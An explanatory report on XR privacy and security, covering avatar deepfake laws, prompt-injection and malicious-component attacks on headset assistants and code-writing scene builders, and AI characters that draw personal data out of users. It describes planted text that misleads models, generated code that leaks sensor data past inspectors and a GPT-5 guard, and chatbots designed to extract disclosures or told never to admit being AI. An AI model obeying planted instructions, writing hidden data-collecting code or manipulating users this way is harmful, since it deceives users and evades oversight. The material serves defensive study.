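The Danish draft exempts imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of power or society, according to the EU's IP Helpdesk (2026). The exemption doesn't cover misinformation that could seriously endanger someone else's rights or essential interests. Mondaq adds that the culture ministry considers content and context relevant. Context is a particular problem for avatars because they can move between settings. An avatar of a prime minister may be an obvious joke on a comedy stage, then deceive people ten minutes later in a room where they are discussing an election. A moderator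 who inspects only the avatar's file can't distinguish between these uses.

Critics of the NO FAKES bill worry that it will push platforms to remove too much. In *Tell Congress*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Trendacosta (2026) argues that the bill would add a new layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the real privacy harms of AI replicas. The worry is reasonable, because a company that risks liability for leaving a replica up, and little for removing a lawful one, has good reason to remove lawful and unlawful replicas alike. The sponsors have responded in part. Representative Salazar's office lists new safeguards for free speech and exemptions for libraries, archives and research institutions in the 2026 version. These help a comedian who ends up in court more than one whose avatar is removed shortly before a show.

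A law with a popular aim can still be vulnerable to legal challenge. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, which generates naked pictures of people from ordinary ones, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the ban. Mike Masnick, editor of the technology site Techdirt, condemns the apps and Musk's own product but thinks the law is far too broad and probably unconstitutional. Narrow rules such as the Take It Down Act are easier to defend, because sexual images of people who did not consent rarely contribute to any argument a court would want to protect, but they are too narrow to cover Leo's case.

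### Enforcement across borders

If Nadia is in Copenhagen, Leo in Texas and the platform in California, the platform is still subject to the GDPR and the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms handle illegal content. Both laws cover foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and the Danish bill relies on this coverage. Once Danish law treats an unauthorised imitation as illegal content, Nadia can report it to the platform through the Act's procedures without finding Leo or suing him, which helps if she knows only his username.

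Removal works best for a file that stays in one place. A platform could delete Leo's avatar of Nadia everywhere, or hide it only from users in Denmark, where it is illegal. If the platform hid it only in Denmark, Danish visitors to a live room would see a blank figure while everyone else still talked to "Nadia". If the real Nadia wanted damages from Leo personally, she might need an American court to enforce a foreign judgment, and the court could refuse if the US Constitution protects the speech.

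Time is a harder problem than distance. The 48-hour deadline in the Take It Down Act is strict for a website, but it is longer than almost any party. By the time a moderator reads Nadia's report, Leo may have logged out, and he can make a new avatar from the same six photographs. *Roblox Supports Key Legislation Against Deepfake Content* (Black, 2025) reported that Roblox supported US legislation against deepfakes in April 2025, but a duty to remove content still depends on the victim knowing about it. Nadia wasn't in the room, so she will probably find out when a friend asks why she was so rude.

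## What can go wrong when a language model reads or builds the scene?

Someone who copies Nadia's avatar deceives the people she meets. An attacker can also deceive Nadia herself by interfering with a language model that describes her surroundings or builds things in them. When she holds up a letter and asks her headset's assistant what it means, a model reads the scene, and an attacker who manipulates that model gives her a wrong answer. When she asks for a red sports car, a model may build it by writing program code, and an attacker who manipulates that model puts unwanted code inside her app.

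### What goes to the model and what comes back

Most assistants query the model only when the user asks a question. The model receives the transcribed question, usually with a camera image and standing instructions from the developer. Some research systems also send the direction of Nadia's gaze, so that the model can tell what she means by "this". The model replies in text, which the headset reads aloud or displays as a label on an object. Other assistants query the model whenever a new object comes into view, so Nadia may not know that a picture has left her headset. People may also look at these pictures. UploadVR reported that subcontractors saw intimate camera queries from Meta's smart glasses and that users could not opt out.

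A builder returns code instead of an answer. De La Torre, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *LLMR*, describe a system for Unity, a game engine. A game engine is the software that draws a 3D scene, simulates its physics and runs its scripts. LLMR uses five language models with different instructions, followed by a compiler:

1. The Planner splits the user's request into smaller tasks.
2. The Scene Analyzer receives a text list of the objects in the scene and summarises the relevant ones.
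3. The Skill Library picks any extra tools the task needs, such as one that downloads 3D models.
4. The Builder writes the code.
5. The Inspector looks for errors and sends faulty code back to the Builder.
6. The compiler turns the code into a working program, and Unity runs it at once.

De La Torre and colleagues treat the code as a random draw from a probability distribution:

code ~ P(code | request, scene)

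The code a language model is likely to generate depends on both the request and the scene, so an attacker who can change either one can change the code without modifying the model.

Newer builders need less equipment and use more information about the user's surroundings. *Vibe Coding XR* (Du, Hersh and colleagues, 2026) took under 90 seconds to turn a typed idea into a headset app that runs in a web browser. *Vibe Coding Reality* (Kolberg, Pabst and colleagues, 2026) added a stored map of the user's room and 26 connected devices, such as lamps, that the finished apps can control. Ten experts made 40 apps with this system and rated 35 of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for doing what they wanted.

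### Why one component can interfere with another

Developers usually build apps partly from other people's components, such as a 3D model or a tool that recognises objects. *Evil Vizier* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when one of these components is malicious. In its threat model, the component does something useful, so a developer adds it without suspecting anything. The component can use whatever the app exposes to its other parts, but it cannot break into the headset or the language model provider's servers. It also can't cancel a question that the app has already sent to the language model, so it has to change something around the question.

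Components in a game engine usually share a scene. In Unity, a script can search for other objects, change their public properties and respond to public events such as a hand gesture. Developers rely on this access, for example to make a door detect a player and open. But the engine doesn't distinguish between scripts the developer trusts and those they don't. A web browser can put an advert in a separate frame to stop it from reading the rest of the page. Zhang and colleagues point out that engines like Unity often lack this kind of barrier between components.

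The headset's operating system may isolate apps from each other, but the malicious component is inside the app. If Nadia has let the app use her camera, the component may be able to use it too. The problem could affect many apps, because Unity and Unreal together account for about 70% of the market for VR app engines, according to *A Multi-Store Privacy Measurement of Virtual Reality App Ecosystem* (2025).

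Moving an app to the web can still leave it open to attack. The survey *Software Engineering Practice in the Virtual Reality/Augmented Reality Software Life Cycle* (2026) describes poor isolation of advertising scripts in web-based virtual reality and attacks that plant malicious JavaScript in metaverse platforms.

### The four demonstrations

Zhang and colleagues attacked four systems, three of them through a malicious component. The attack on the fourth, Meta's glasses, used text in the physical world, so it fits their broader idea of tampering with a model's surroundings but not the threat model described above.

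| System | Assumption that failed | What the user experienced |
|---|---|---|
| QuestCameraKit on Meta Quest 3 | The answer she hears belongs to her question | Wrong directions, irrelevant answers, refusals |
| Meta AI on Ray-Ban glasses | Text in view is information, not an instruction | False nutrition facts, an advert instead of a description |
| Google's XR-Objects on Android | The picture sent to the model shows the real world | False prices, names and allergy information |
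| Microsoft's LLMR on HoloLens 2 | The Builder receives the request she made | Wrong or obstructive objects, deleted objects, exposed sensor readings |

QuestCameraKit is a package that lets developers send a spoken question and a camera image to a model, in this case GPT-4o. The user makes a hand gesture before asking, and any component in the app can detect it. When the malicious component detected the gesture, it sent its own question, and the answer to that question drowned out the answer to the user's. A user who asked the way to a door heard the opposite direction. OpenAI's safety filters blocked one openly dangerous request, but the user then heard only a refusal and still didn't get an answer to her question.

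The researchers attacked the Ray-Ban glasses with prompt injection through the camera image, using misleading text on stickers and screens. The assistant gave the wrong calorie count for a packet of biscuits, and it announced a sale when the wearer asked what was on a screen.

The tests also covered ordinary hazards with no attacker involved. The assistant explained how to wash a pile of dishes without mentioning the phone among them, and gave a heating time for a bowl that held a metal spoon and no food. Removing planted text would not prevent these errors, because the model failed to detect the danger. In the Quest test, GPT-4o's response included a warning about metal in the microwave but also missed the phone.

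XR-Objects adds information to everyday objects, such as a drink's price and calories beside the bottle. It detects an object, crops a screenshot to that object and sends the crop to a Gemini model. The screenshot includes virtual content as well as the camera image. In the attack, a malicious component drew faint text over the view that the user could easily overlook but the model could read. The app then showed a false price of $9,999 for a drink. A real attacker would presumably choose a believable price, or hide an allergy warning to promote one brand over another.

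These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed. Zhang and colleagues give examples without success rates, and three of the four systems were research prototypes or developers' packages. Only the Ray-Ban assistant was a finished consumer product.

### How often does planted text work?

*Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did later measure success rates for text in the physical world. The researchers printed misleading instructions, placed them in real indoor scenes and took more than 200 photographs with Meta smart glasses. They showed the photographs to 12 models and gave them six kinds of task, such as finding an exit or judging whether the way ahead was safe. The attacker knew the kind of place but not what the wearer would ask.

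They also tested a defence that finds text in the picture, uses another language model to rate how likely each piece is to be a malicious instruction, and blurs the suspicious ones. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against five of the models before and after blurring.

| Model | Wrong exit direction | Hidden danger on stairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% → 12% | 100% → 15% |
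| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23% → 0% | 88% → 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54% → 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 62% → 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 62% → 23% |

A model that resists one kind of attack can therefore fail badly at another, so a single test is weak evidence of an assistant's overall security. The individual rates are also imprecise. Most are multiples of 1/26, which suggests that each is based on about 26 photographs. Distance mattered more than lighting or viewing angle. Across all tasks, the attack on Qwen3-VL-235B succeeded in 67% of cases from one metre but only 29% from two and a half metres.

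Blurring sharply reduced most of the rates, but these figures do not measure how often the filter would hide a genuine warning sign. Such mistakes matter most to blind users, who may depend on the assistant to read signs. Even sighted wearers may not notice an attack. Li and colleagues also tried text in languages the wearer might not read and ink visible only under ultraviolet light.

The weakness also affects autonomous systems besides glasses. UC Santa Cruz (2026) describes research in which misleading text in their surroundings hijacked their decisions.

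Another possible defence is to have a model check the finished view for virtual content that contradicts itself. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu, Jiang et al., 2026) tested this on 312 videos recorded with a Quest 3. Half contained a contradiction, such as an arrow pointing left beside text that says the toilets are on the right. GPT-5 was the most accurate of the 11 models, at 88%, but took about 19 seconds per check, by which time Nadia could already have followed the arrow. GPT-4o took about seven seconds and reached 85%.

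If only one scene in 100 contained a contradiction, and GPT-5 missed contradictions and raised false alarms at the same rate, about 93% of its alarms would be false. The method looks for contradictions between virtual objects, so it might also miss a false but believable price if nothing else in view contradicted it.

### When a model writes the malicious code

The attack on LLMR has more serious consequences because the model's output runs as a program. LLMR stores the request for its Builder in a text field that other components can change. The malicious component added an instruction to this field, and the Builder wrote code for the altered request.

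Some of the resulting code interfered with what the user could see or do. It covered the user's object with a larger one, blocked her clicks with an invisible object, or faked her clicks. Earlier researchers had shown that such tricks work in augmented reality, but had to design each one by hand for a particular scene. A code-writing model can adapt them to any scene from a short instruction. In another case, the code deleted other objects, which could destroy someone else's work in a shared world.

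The generated code also collected data the user had not asked it to use. Zhang and colleagues got it to print her coordinates, the headset's motion-sensor readings and its processor load. In a Unity scene, coordinates normally give a position in the room or virtual world, not a street address, but they are still sensitive because head movements can identify her. Processor load may also be sensitive, because earlier research used similar signals to work out which app someone was running and what they were doing.

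Zhang and colleagues demonstrated that generated code can collect these readings, but they did not demonstrate a complete theft, because printing the readings does not send them to an attacker. They suggest that the code could attach the readings to an object in a shared world, so that another user's device would receive them, but they do not report testing this.

An attacker might use the language model to hide malicious code from reviewers. Unity lets ordinary scripts read the headset's acceleration and rotation, so a malicious component could often collect this data itself, but a reviewer who inspected the component might find the code that does so. If the Builder writes that code instead, the component needs to contain only a sentence of text, and the harmful program doesn't exist until the app is running.

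The model also becomes more useful to an attacker if the code it writes has more permissions than the component requesting it. Microsoft's *Security and On-the-Fly Code Generation* warns programmers more generally about programs that generate code for a less trusted part of the software and run it with greater trust. Suppose a platform bars a component from reading the motion sensors but lets it send requests to the Builder. If the Builder's code can use the sensors, the component can get the readings anyway.

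### Why the usual checks miss it

All the malicious code passed LLMR's Inspector, which was working as designed. The Inspector checks for errors that would stop code from compiling or running, and code that reads a sensor can be free of such errors.

Other builders check for similar things. Du and colleagues count an app as passing if it starts and runs without uncaught errors, and state that passing does not show whether the app does what the user wanted. Up to 95.5% of their apps passed on the first attempt. CoplayDev's *Roslyn Script Validation*, part of the documentation for a tool that lets language models write scripts in Unity projects, describes a stricter check for undefined names and types. None of these checks covers whether code should have access to the data it uses.

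Kolberg and colleagues' system lists every feature in the user's request and confirms that the app contains each one. This can catch missing features but, as described, it does not check for unwanted extras. If an attacker had changed the request beforehand, the list would also include the attacker's features.

Unrequested additions are also a poor warning sign, because models that build scenes well often make them. Kolberg and colleagues rated apps higher for adding suitable details that the prompt had not mentioned, and one participant was pleased when a "funny-looking skeleton" came with sunglasses. Users are unlikely to find hidden behaviour by reading the code. One of the ten experts said there was "no chance to understand" the code of such an app.

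### The test with GPT-5

Zhang and colleagues tried using a stronger model as a guard by asking GPT-5 to check 14 malicious instructions, and the code LLMR had produced from them, for security or safety problems. GPT-5 flagged four of the instructions and four of the code samples. Two cases were in both groups, so it caught 6 of the 14, or 43%. It did worst on code that changed an object's behaviour or exposed data.

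Fourteen cases are too few to establish a reliable detection rate. Even if they were a random sample of such attacks, the result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 21% to 67%. The test also included no harmless code, so it did not measure the false-alarm rate.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 was trained on too little XR code. The test may also have made the task harder, because GPT-5 did not receive the user's original request when it checked the code. Code that creates a cube is suspicious only if the user asked for a sphere, and code that reads her position may be essential in a game where a ball bounces off her hands.

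Models have improved since September 2025, and a current one might well catch more malicious code. Kolberg and colleagues used newer models, including Claude Opus 5, but tested how well they built apps. The 2026 experiments by Li and Xiu and their colleagues concern misleading text and images. None of these experiments updates the figure of 6 out of 14. A useful repeat of the test would give the guard the original request and mix the malicious code with plenty of harmless code that uses the same sensors.

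### Which defences would have stopped the attacks?

Other defences limit what software can do, so they don't depend on recognising malicious code. Permissions control access to resources such as sensors and the network. Isolation separates a component from the rest of the app. Restricted code limits generated programs to approved commands. Zhang and colleagues did not test the four defences in the table, and the entries are judgements based on how each attack worked.

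| Defence | Quest 3 | Ray-Ban glasses | XR-Objects | LLMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions for each component | Perhaps, by blocking its access to a model | No | Only if drawing over the view needs permission | Not if the Builder's code keeps wider permissions |
| Isolation of components | Yes | No | Only if screenshots leave out the component's drawings | Yes, by protecting the request |
| Restricted code | No | No | No | Stops sensor leaks, but not every harmful object |
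| User confirmation | Unlikely | Not for a wrong answer | Unlikely | Perhaps, if it names the data the code will use |

Isolation would have helped most, and Roblox already offers a version of it. *Vulnerabilities from third-party assets* tells creators that Roblox's moderation cannot catch every malicious script, and calls sandboxing the most effective defence against hidden code. A creator puts a third-party asset in a sandbox and sets whether its scripts run on the player's device or the server, which parts of the game they can reach, and which functions of the scripting language and engine they can use.

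Unlike a check by GPT-5, the sandbox doesn't depend on recognizing a malicious script. Roblox's *Script Capabilities Preview* explains that the engine blocks a forbidden action when the script attempts it, however well an attacker has disguised the code. Roblox's scripting language, Luau, was also built to run untrusted code. But creators have to turn the sandbox on and configure it correctly. The feature is in beta, and Roblox warns that some functions may fail inside a sandbox.

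Unity developers can restrict generated code in a similar way. *Roslyn C#*, a compiler that lets a running Unity app load new code, can reject code that uses forbidden parts of the programming library. Choosing what to forbid is difficult. Unity's standard input tools report both clicks and acceleration, so banning them all would also disable a ball that bounces when Nadia clicks it. A better rule would let the code detect clicks on the ball but not read the motion sensors. That rule would still let the code create a large cube in front of her, because making objects is the Builder's job.

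A more specific remedy for the XR-Objects attack would be to send the model the original camera picture instead of a screenshot, so that text drawn by another component never reaches it. Zhang and colleagues recommend limiting access to the combined picture or marking which parts are virtual, but neither measure would stop an attack that uses a sticker on a real bottle.

They also advise developers to make gestures and other triggers private, which would have removed the cue used in the Quest attack. This is worth doing but weaker than isolation, because programmers mark code as private mainly to prevent mistakes, and in C# other code running in the same program can often get around the restriction.

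User confirmation is least useful when the attack only changes an answer, because Nadia has no reason to doubt what she hears. It could help with generated code if the question were specific enough for her to judge, such as "Allow this car to record how your head moves?" instead of "Run this code?" If the app asks too often, she will learn to agree without reading.

Confirmation matters more once a model can act outside the headset. Gizmodo's *Please Don’t Hack Your Ray-Ban Smart Glasses to Buy Things for You* describes people connecting their glasses to software that shops for them, and calls it a huge security risk. A planted instruction could cost the wearer money. The builder by Kolberg and colleagues can control real devices but has no explicit policy for when to do so. In their study, it covered physical picture frames with virtual images when a participant wanted to change the pictures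 on the frames themselves. That mistake was harmless, as is a lamp turning on unexpectedly, but an app should require confirmation before it unlocks a door or turns on a heater.

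## Do AI-driven characters get users to disclose more about themselves?

A language model can expose Nadia's private life even when nobody has tampered with it. An AI-driven shopkeeper in a virtual world can ask about her, and she may answer. Experiments with typed chatbots show that developers can make them very effective at getting people to disclose personal information. There is less evidence on whether a face, a voice and a shared virtual room make people disclose more.

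### How a language model plays a character

Lim, Schmälzle and Bente (2024) built a health coach that sits in a virtual living room. Its design, described in *Artificial social influence via human-embodied AI agent interaction in immersive virtual reality*, is typical. When the user speaks, one program turns the speech into text and sends it to GPT-4, and another turns the model's reply into speech. The coach's lips roughly follow the words, and its eyes follow the user.

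The character's persona comes from standing instructions sent to the model with every request. The coach's instructions gave it a name and a job, and told it to build rapport by asking follow-up questions and telling stories about itself as if it were human, and never to say that it was an AI. Other developers write fuller biographies. *How LLMs are Shaping the Future of Virtual Reality* (Özkaya, Berrezueta-Guzman and Wagner, 2025) describes an educational platform whose characters each have their own personality and background.

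The model keeps nothing between requests, so the program must resend the recent conversation each time. To give a character a longer memory, a developer can store notes such as "Nadia's sister is getting divorced" and add the relevant ones to later requests. These notes are ordinary text that the developer can read, copy or delete.

According to *InterView-C* (Schrottenbacher, Hammerla and colleagues, 2026), most models that accept several kinds of input take text, images and sound, but not gaze, facial expressions or body movement. A developer who wants the shopkeeper to respond to where Nadia is looking can convert her gaze into words, such as "the user is looking at the sword". A transcript leaves out her tone of voice, so to use it the model needs either the recording itself or a label such as "hesitant" added by another program.

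Users already share very private information with some AI characters. *The Feasibility and Usability of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Conversational Agent* describes Xaia, a robot therapist that runs on GPT-4 and talks to patients in virtual nature scenes. It prompts patients for their medical history and sends recordings of their voices to a server that complies with US health-privacy law. That law would not normally cover what users tell a game character, such as a shopkeeper.

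### What conversation adds to sensor data

Sensors record what Nadia's body does, and a model can only guess about her life from that data. In conversation, she can say outright where she works, why she left her last job or what she plans to do next year. She can also reveal things about people who have never used a headset, such as her sister.

Characters can also ask users for information that sensors don't provide. Software can link two of Nadia's accounts by recognising her movements, but someone still has to connect them to a name, which a character can ask her for. A model that infers illness from movement may flag many healthy people, but a character could pick out many of those who are ill by asking how they have been feeling.

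Sensors can add to what people reveal in speech. Lim and colleagues recorded gaze during the conversations with their coach and found that men spent a larger share of the time looking at a female coach than at a male one. The group was small, but people give away this kind of information without choosing to.

Schrottenbacher and colleagues recorded what people said and how they moved in 27 virtual reality interviews. The interviewers were human, but they and the interviewees met only as avatars. The questions covered income, conflicts with partners and traits such as narcissism. Headsets recorded gaze, face, body and hands about 18 times a second. The researchers synchronized the data, so a single search can retrieve a person's gaze and facial movements during a particular answer. They withheld the sound recordings, replaced names with placeholders and made users of the data promise not to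 identify anyone, but they acknowledge that some risk remains. A commercial AI character could collect a similar record in about 20 minutes, though it would get much less data from a phone than from a headset.

### An experiment with chatbots designed to collect personal data

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested how much a chatbot's instructions affect what people disclose. They analysed conversations with 502 adults recruited online, each of whom talked to one of 12 chatbots. The chatbots combined three language models with four strategies:

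- The *ordinary* chatbot had no instructions to collect personal data.
- The *direct* chatbot openly asked for it at every turn.
- The *benefit* chatbot answered the user's question first and then asked.
- The *social* chatbot also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and assured users that it would not judge them.

The participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, but learned only afterwards that the study was about disclosure. They could talk about whatever they liked. The researchers used software to search each conversation for 103 kinds of personal information and count the items it found. One researcher checked 60 conversations by hand and largely agreed with the software (0.82 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

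The researchers also checked some answers against the participants' records at the recruitment company, which include age, gender and country. They confirmed that 40 people in a sample had given false information.

| Strategy | Personal data collected | People confirmed to have given false data, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Least | 3 |
| Direct | Most, level with benefit | 16 |
| Benefit | Most, level with direct | 17 |
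| Social | More than ordinary, less than the other two | 4 |

Zhan and colleagues call the social strategy the clear winner because its data were more truthful and its users less suspicious, although it collected less data than the direct and benefit strategies. People trusted the social chatbot about as much as the ordinary one and found its questions about as relevant. They rated the direct and benefit chatbots as riskier. The totals include false answers, and the researchers did not recalculate them without those answers, so the experiment doesn't show which strategy collected the most true information. The ordinary chatbot received few false answers, which is unsurprising because it rarely asked for anything.

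The three chatbots designed to collect data asked for it about equally often, so the social one drew less suspicion because of how it asked. Its questions followed from what the user had just said. By contrast, when one person wanted advice about changing jobs, the benefit chatbot asked for their name and age. A user of the direct chatbot wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Nobody reported discomfort with the social chatbot's questions, and one participant compared using it to chatting with a friend. However, a few people found its stories inauthentic.

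The researchers also gave 50 other people an optional form that offered a more personal chat in return for their details. Only 12 (24%) filled in any of it. In two comparable chatbot groups, which used the largest model with the benefit and social strategies, 97.5% and 93% of people disclosed something. The gap is large, though the comparison is not exact because the form asked for everything at once and the chatbots could keep asking. The chatbots also drew out stories that the form did not. One participant who wanted honeymoon ideas ended up explaining that her mother opposed the marriage.

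The largest model collected more personal information than the two smaller ones. Its users noticed that its requests were excessive, but did not rate it as a greater privacy risk. All three models are much less capable than those of late 2026, which may be better at getting people to disclose information, though the experiment can't show this.

The study used typed conversations on a web page, without avatars, voices or a virtual world. Each person had only one conversation, so the results don't show what happens when someone returns to the same character for months. Some participants may have trusted the chatbot because a university ran the study.

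### Does a face or a body make people say more?

People may disclose more in virtual reality because of presence, the feeling of really being in a place or with someone. Lim and colleagues had 40 people talk to an AI coach through a headset and 20 type to a text version with the same instructions. On a scale from 1 to 5, headset users rated their sense of being in the same place as the coach at 3.49, compared with 2.58 for text users. The difference in their sense of psychological connection was smaller, at 3.16 compared with 2.81. The study did not measure disclosure, so any link from presence to disclosure is an inference. The two versions also differed in face, voice and headset all at once, so the study can't show which of these mattered.

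People may also disclose more to an artificial agent as they grow attached to it, according to work cited in *Talking surveys* (Krajcovic, Demcak and Kuric, 2026). *When AI chatbots understand emotions* describes a virtual-reality study in which a character's emotional tone affected how close children felt to it. They were more likely to disclose things about themselves when the character expressed subdued negative emotions, such as sadness. This is more direct evidence from virtual reality, but it concerns how a character talks about its feelings. It doesn't show that people disclose more to a character in a headset than to a chatbot on a screen.

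Having a character tell users about its invented troubles does not always work. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes mixed results, including one chatbot that made deep disclosures about itself but failed to create intimacy.

Krajcovic and colleagues tested the effect of a face more directly, though on an ordinary screen. They asked 80 people in the UK to complete one of two questionnaires about themselves while a language model asked follow-up questions. Half spoke to a realistic video avatar and half typed to a chatbot. Answers averaged 29 words with the avatar and 14 with the chatbot. Each answer contained an average of 1.68 personal facts with the avatar and 1.32 with the chatbot, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069).

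The result is inconclusive, so it doesn't show that the avatar had no effect. The number of facts varied much more from person to person with the avatar, and 17% of answers to it contained more than two facts, compared with 6% for the chatbot. Some people may therefore disclose much more to a face while others hardly change. Speaking is also easier than typing, which alone could explain the longer answers. The researchers work for a company that makes survey tools, so they have an interest in avatars that make surveys more engaging.

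AI-driven characters may be least likely to increase disclosure when the subject is embarrassing. Krajcovic and colleagues cite experiments in which people admitted less on sensitive questions when they saw a person's or an artificial character's face. A face can make people feel judged, and some people find realistic characters unsettling. Of the 40 people who had used the avatar, 18 would have preferred to switch to text and 13 wanted to keep talking to it. In a shared world, users may also hold back because others can hear them or because wearing the headset reminds them that they are being recorded.

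People will therefore probably say more to an avatar, but they may not tell it more secrets. Nadia might tell a friendly shopkeeper avatar a lot about her job and family, but prefer to type a question about her debts or health.

### When a character explains privacy policies

A character can also help people protect their data. Freiberger, Dresch and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for a mock app store in virtual reality in *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?* The assistant used GPT-4o to rate each app's privacy policy in ten categories, with red, yellow and green lights, and to answer questions about the policy. One version was a text chatbot, and the other was a humanoid avatar that stood behind a desk and gave short spoken answers.

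The 21 participants first chose among three productivity apps without help, with the option to reject all three. They then repeated the task with each version of the assistant, in varying order and with different apps each time. With the assistant, they asked an average of nine follow-up questions and looked most often at the ratings for user rights, consent and access to sensors.

Privacy rarely decided which app participants wanted. Price, usefulness and appearance mattered more, but some participants ruled out apps with poor privacy ratings, which Freiberger and colleagues call a veto. This suggests that a privacy warning is most useful before someone installs an app or starts a conversation, when it is still easy to refuse.

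Some participants found the avatar natural and engaging, but one "hated having someone stare" and others disliked having to wait for it to finish speaking. The text version let them reread answers.

The study was small, and 14 of the participants were students. Participants always chose without the assistant first and explained their thinking aloud in a laboratory, which may have made them more careful than usual. The researchers did not test whether participants understood the policies correctly or whether GPT-4o had rated them accurately, so a mistaken red light could have led someone to reject a good app. The assistant also sent speech to a Meta service and questions to OpenAI, so people who ask it about privacy also disclose information, including what worries them.

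### Labels and verified identity

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to ensure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It is often not obvious in a virtual world, where people and artificial characters both appear as avatars. People may no longer be able to tell even on a video call. Nautilus' *Creating Fake People is a Terrible Idea* (2026) discusses Griffin, a video character that its maker, Tavus, presents as indistinguishable from a real person in conversation.

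Labelling a character as AI can make users feel less close to it. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* found that people felt closer to an AI than to a human partner, but only when the researchers had labelled the AI as human. The AI's replies contained more apparent self-disclosure than the human ones, and people felt somewhat closer to partners who disclosed more.

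However, a label is unlikely to stop people from disclosing information. Everyone in the experiment by Zhan and colleagues knew they were talking to a chatbot, yet more than 90% of those whose chatbot was designed to collect data gave it some. From the label "AI character", Nadia can learn what she is talking to, but not who receives her answers or why the character is asking. A better label would name the operator and stay visible above the character's head, since people may join a conversation halfway through.

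A dishonest operator can also leave the label off. Vică, Uszkai and colleagues (2026), in *Avatarobots and the crisis of democracy*, argue that political communication in the metaverse should have a verifiable origin. The same principle could apply to a shopkeeper character. A platform could check who operates each character and show users the result, so that they don't have to rely on what the character says about itself. The platform would have to do this without making every human user reveal their name, since that would expose the kind of personal information the check is meant to protect.

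### Limits on memory, sensors and recording

If a character's memory of Nadia is erased after each visit, it can't build up a picture of her over months. But a memory limit would not have stopped the chatbots in the 2025 experiment, which got people to disclose information in a single conversation. The limit also has to cover the developer's records. If the company keeps the transcript after the shopkeeper's memory is erased, the limit protects Nadia very little and may even encourage her to say more. Stored notes are easier to delete than data in a trained model, but that helps only if the company has not used the conversations for training.

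Keeping sensor data away from the character would do more to prevent combined records like the one Schrottenbacher and colleagues made. A shopkeeper character can sell a sword without continuously recording Nadia's eyes and face. If she asks "How much is this?", the headset could send only the name of the object she is looking at. Speech and gaze data also have to stay separate in storage, because a developer who receives them in two files with matching times can recombine them. Separating the data doesn't protect facts that she states aloud.

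A visible recording notice is easy to add and could give Nadia the chance to leave, especially if it appears before the conversation starts and identifies who will keep the recording. The app-rating results suggest that some people would leave. A notice may have less effect on those who stay. Many users of the direct chatbots felt that the chatbots asked for too much, yet they disclosed more than users of the social chatbot did, although some gave vague or false answers. People would also soon stop noticing a small red light that is always on.

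These remedies depend mostly on users, but the social chatbot succeeded because people saw little reason to be careful. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend that platforms audit the chatbots they host. A platform could have test users talk to each character and count how often it asks for personal details its role doesn't require. For example, the audit would count a virtual shopkeeper asking Nadia why her sister is getting divorced, but not a virtual doctor asking about Nadia's health.
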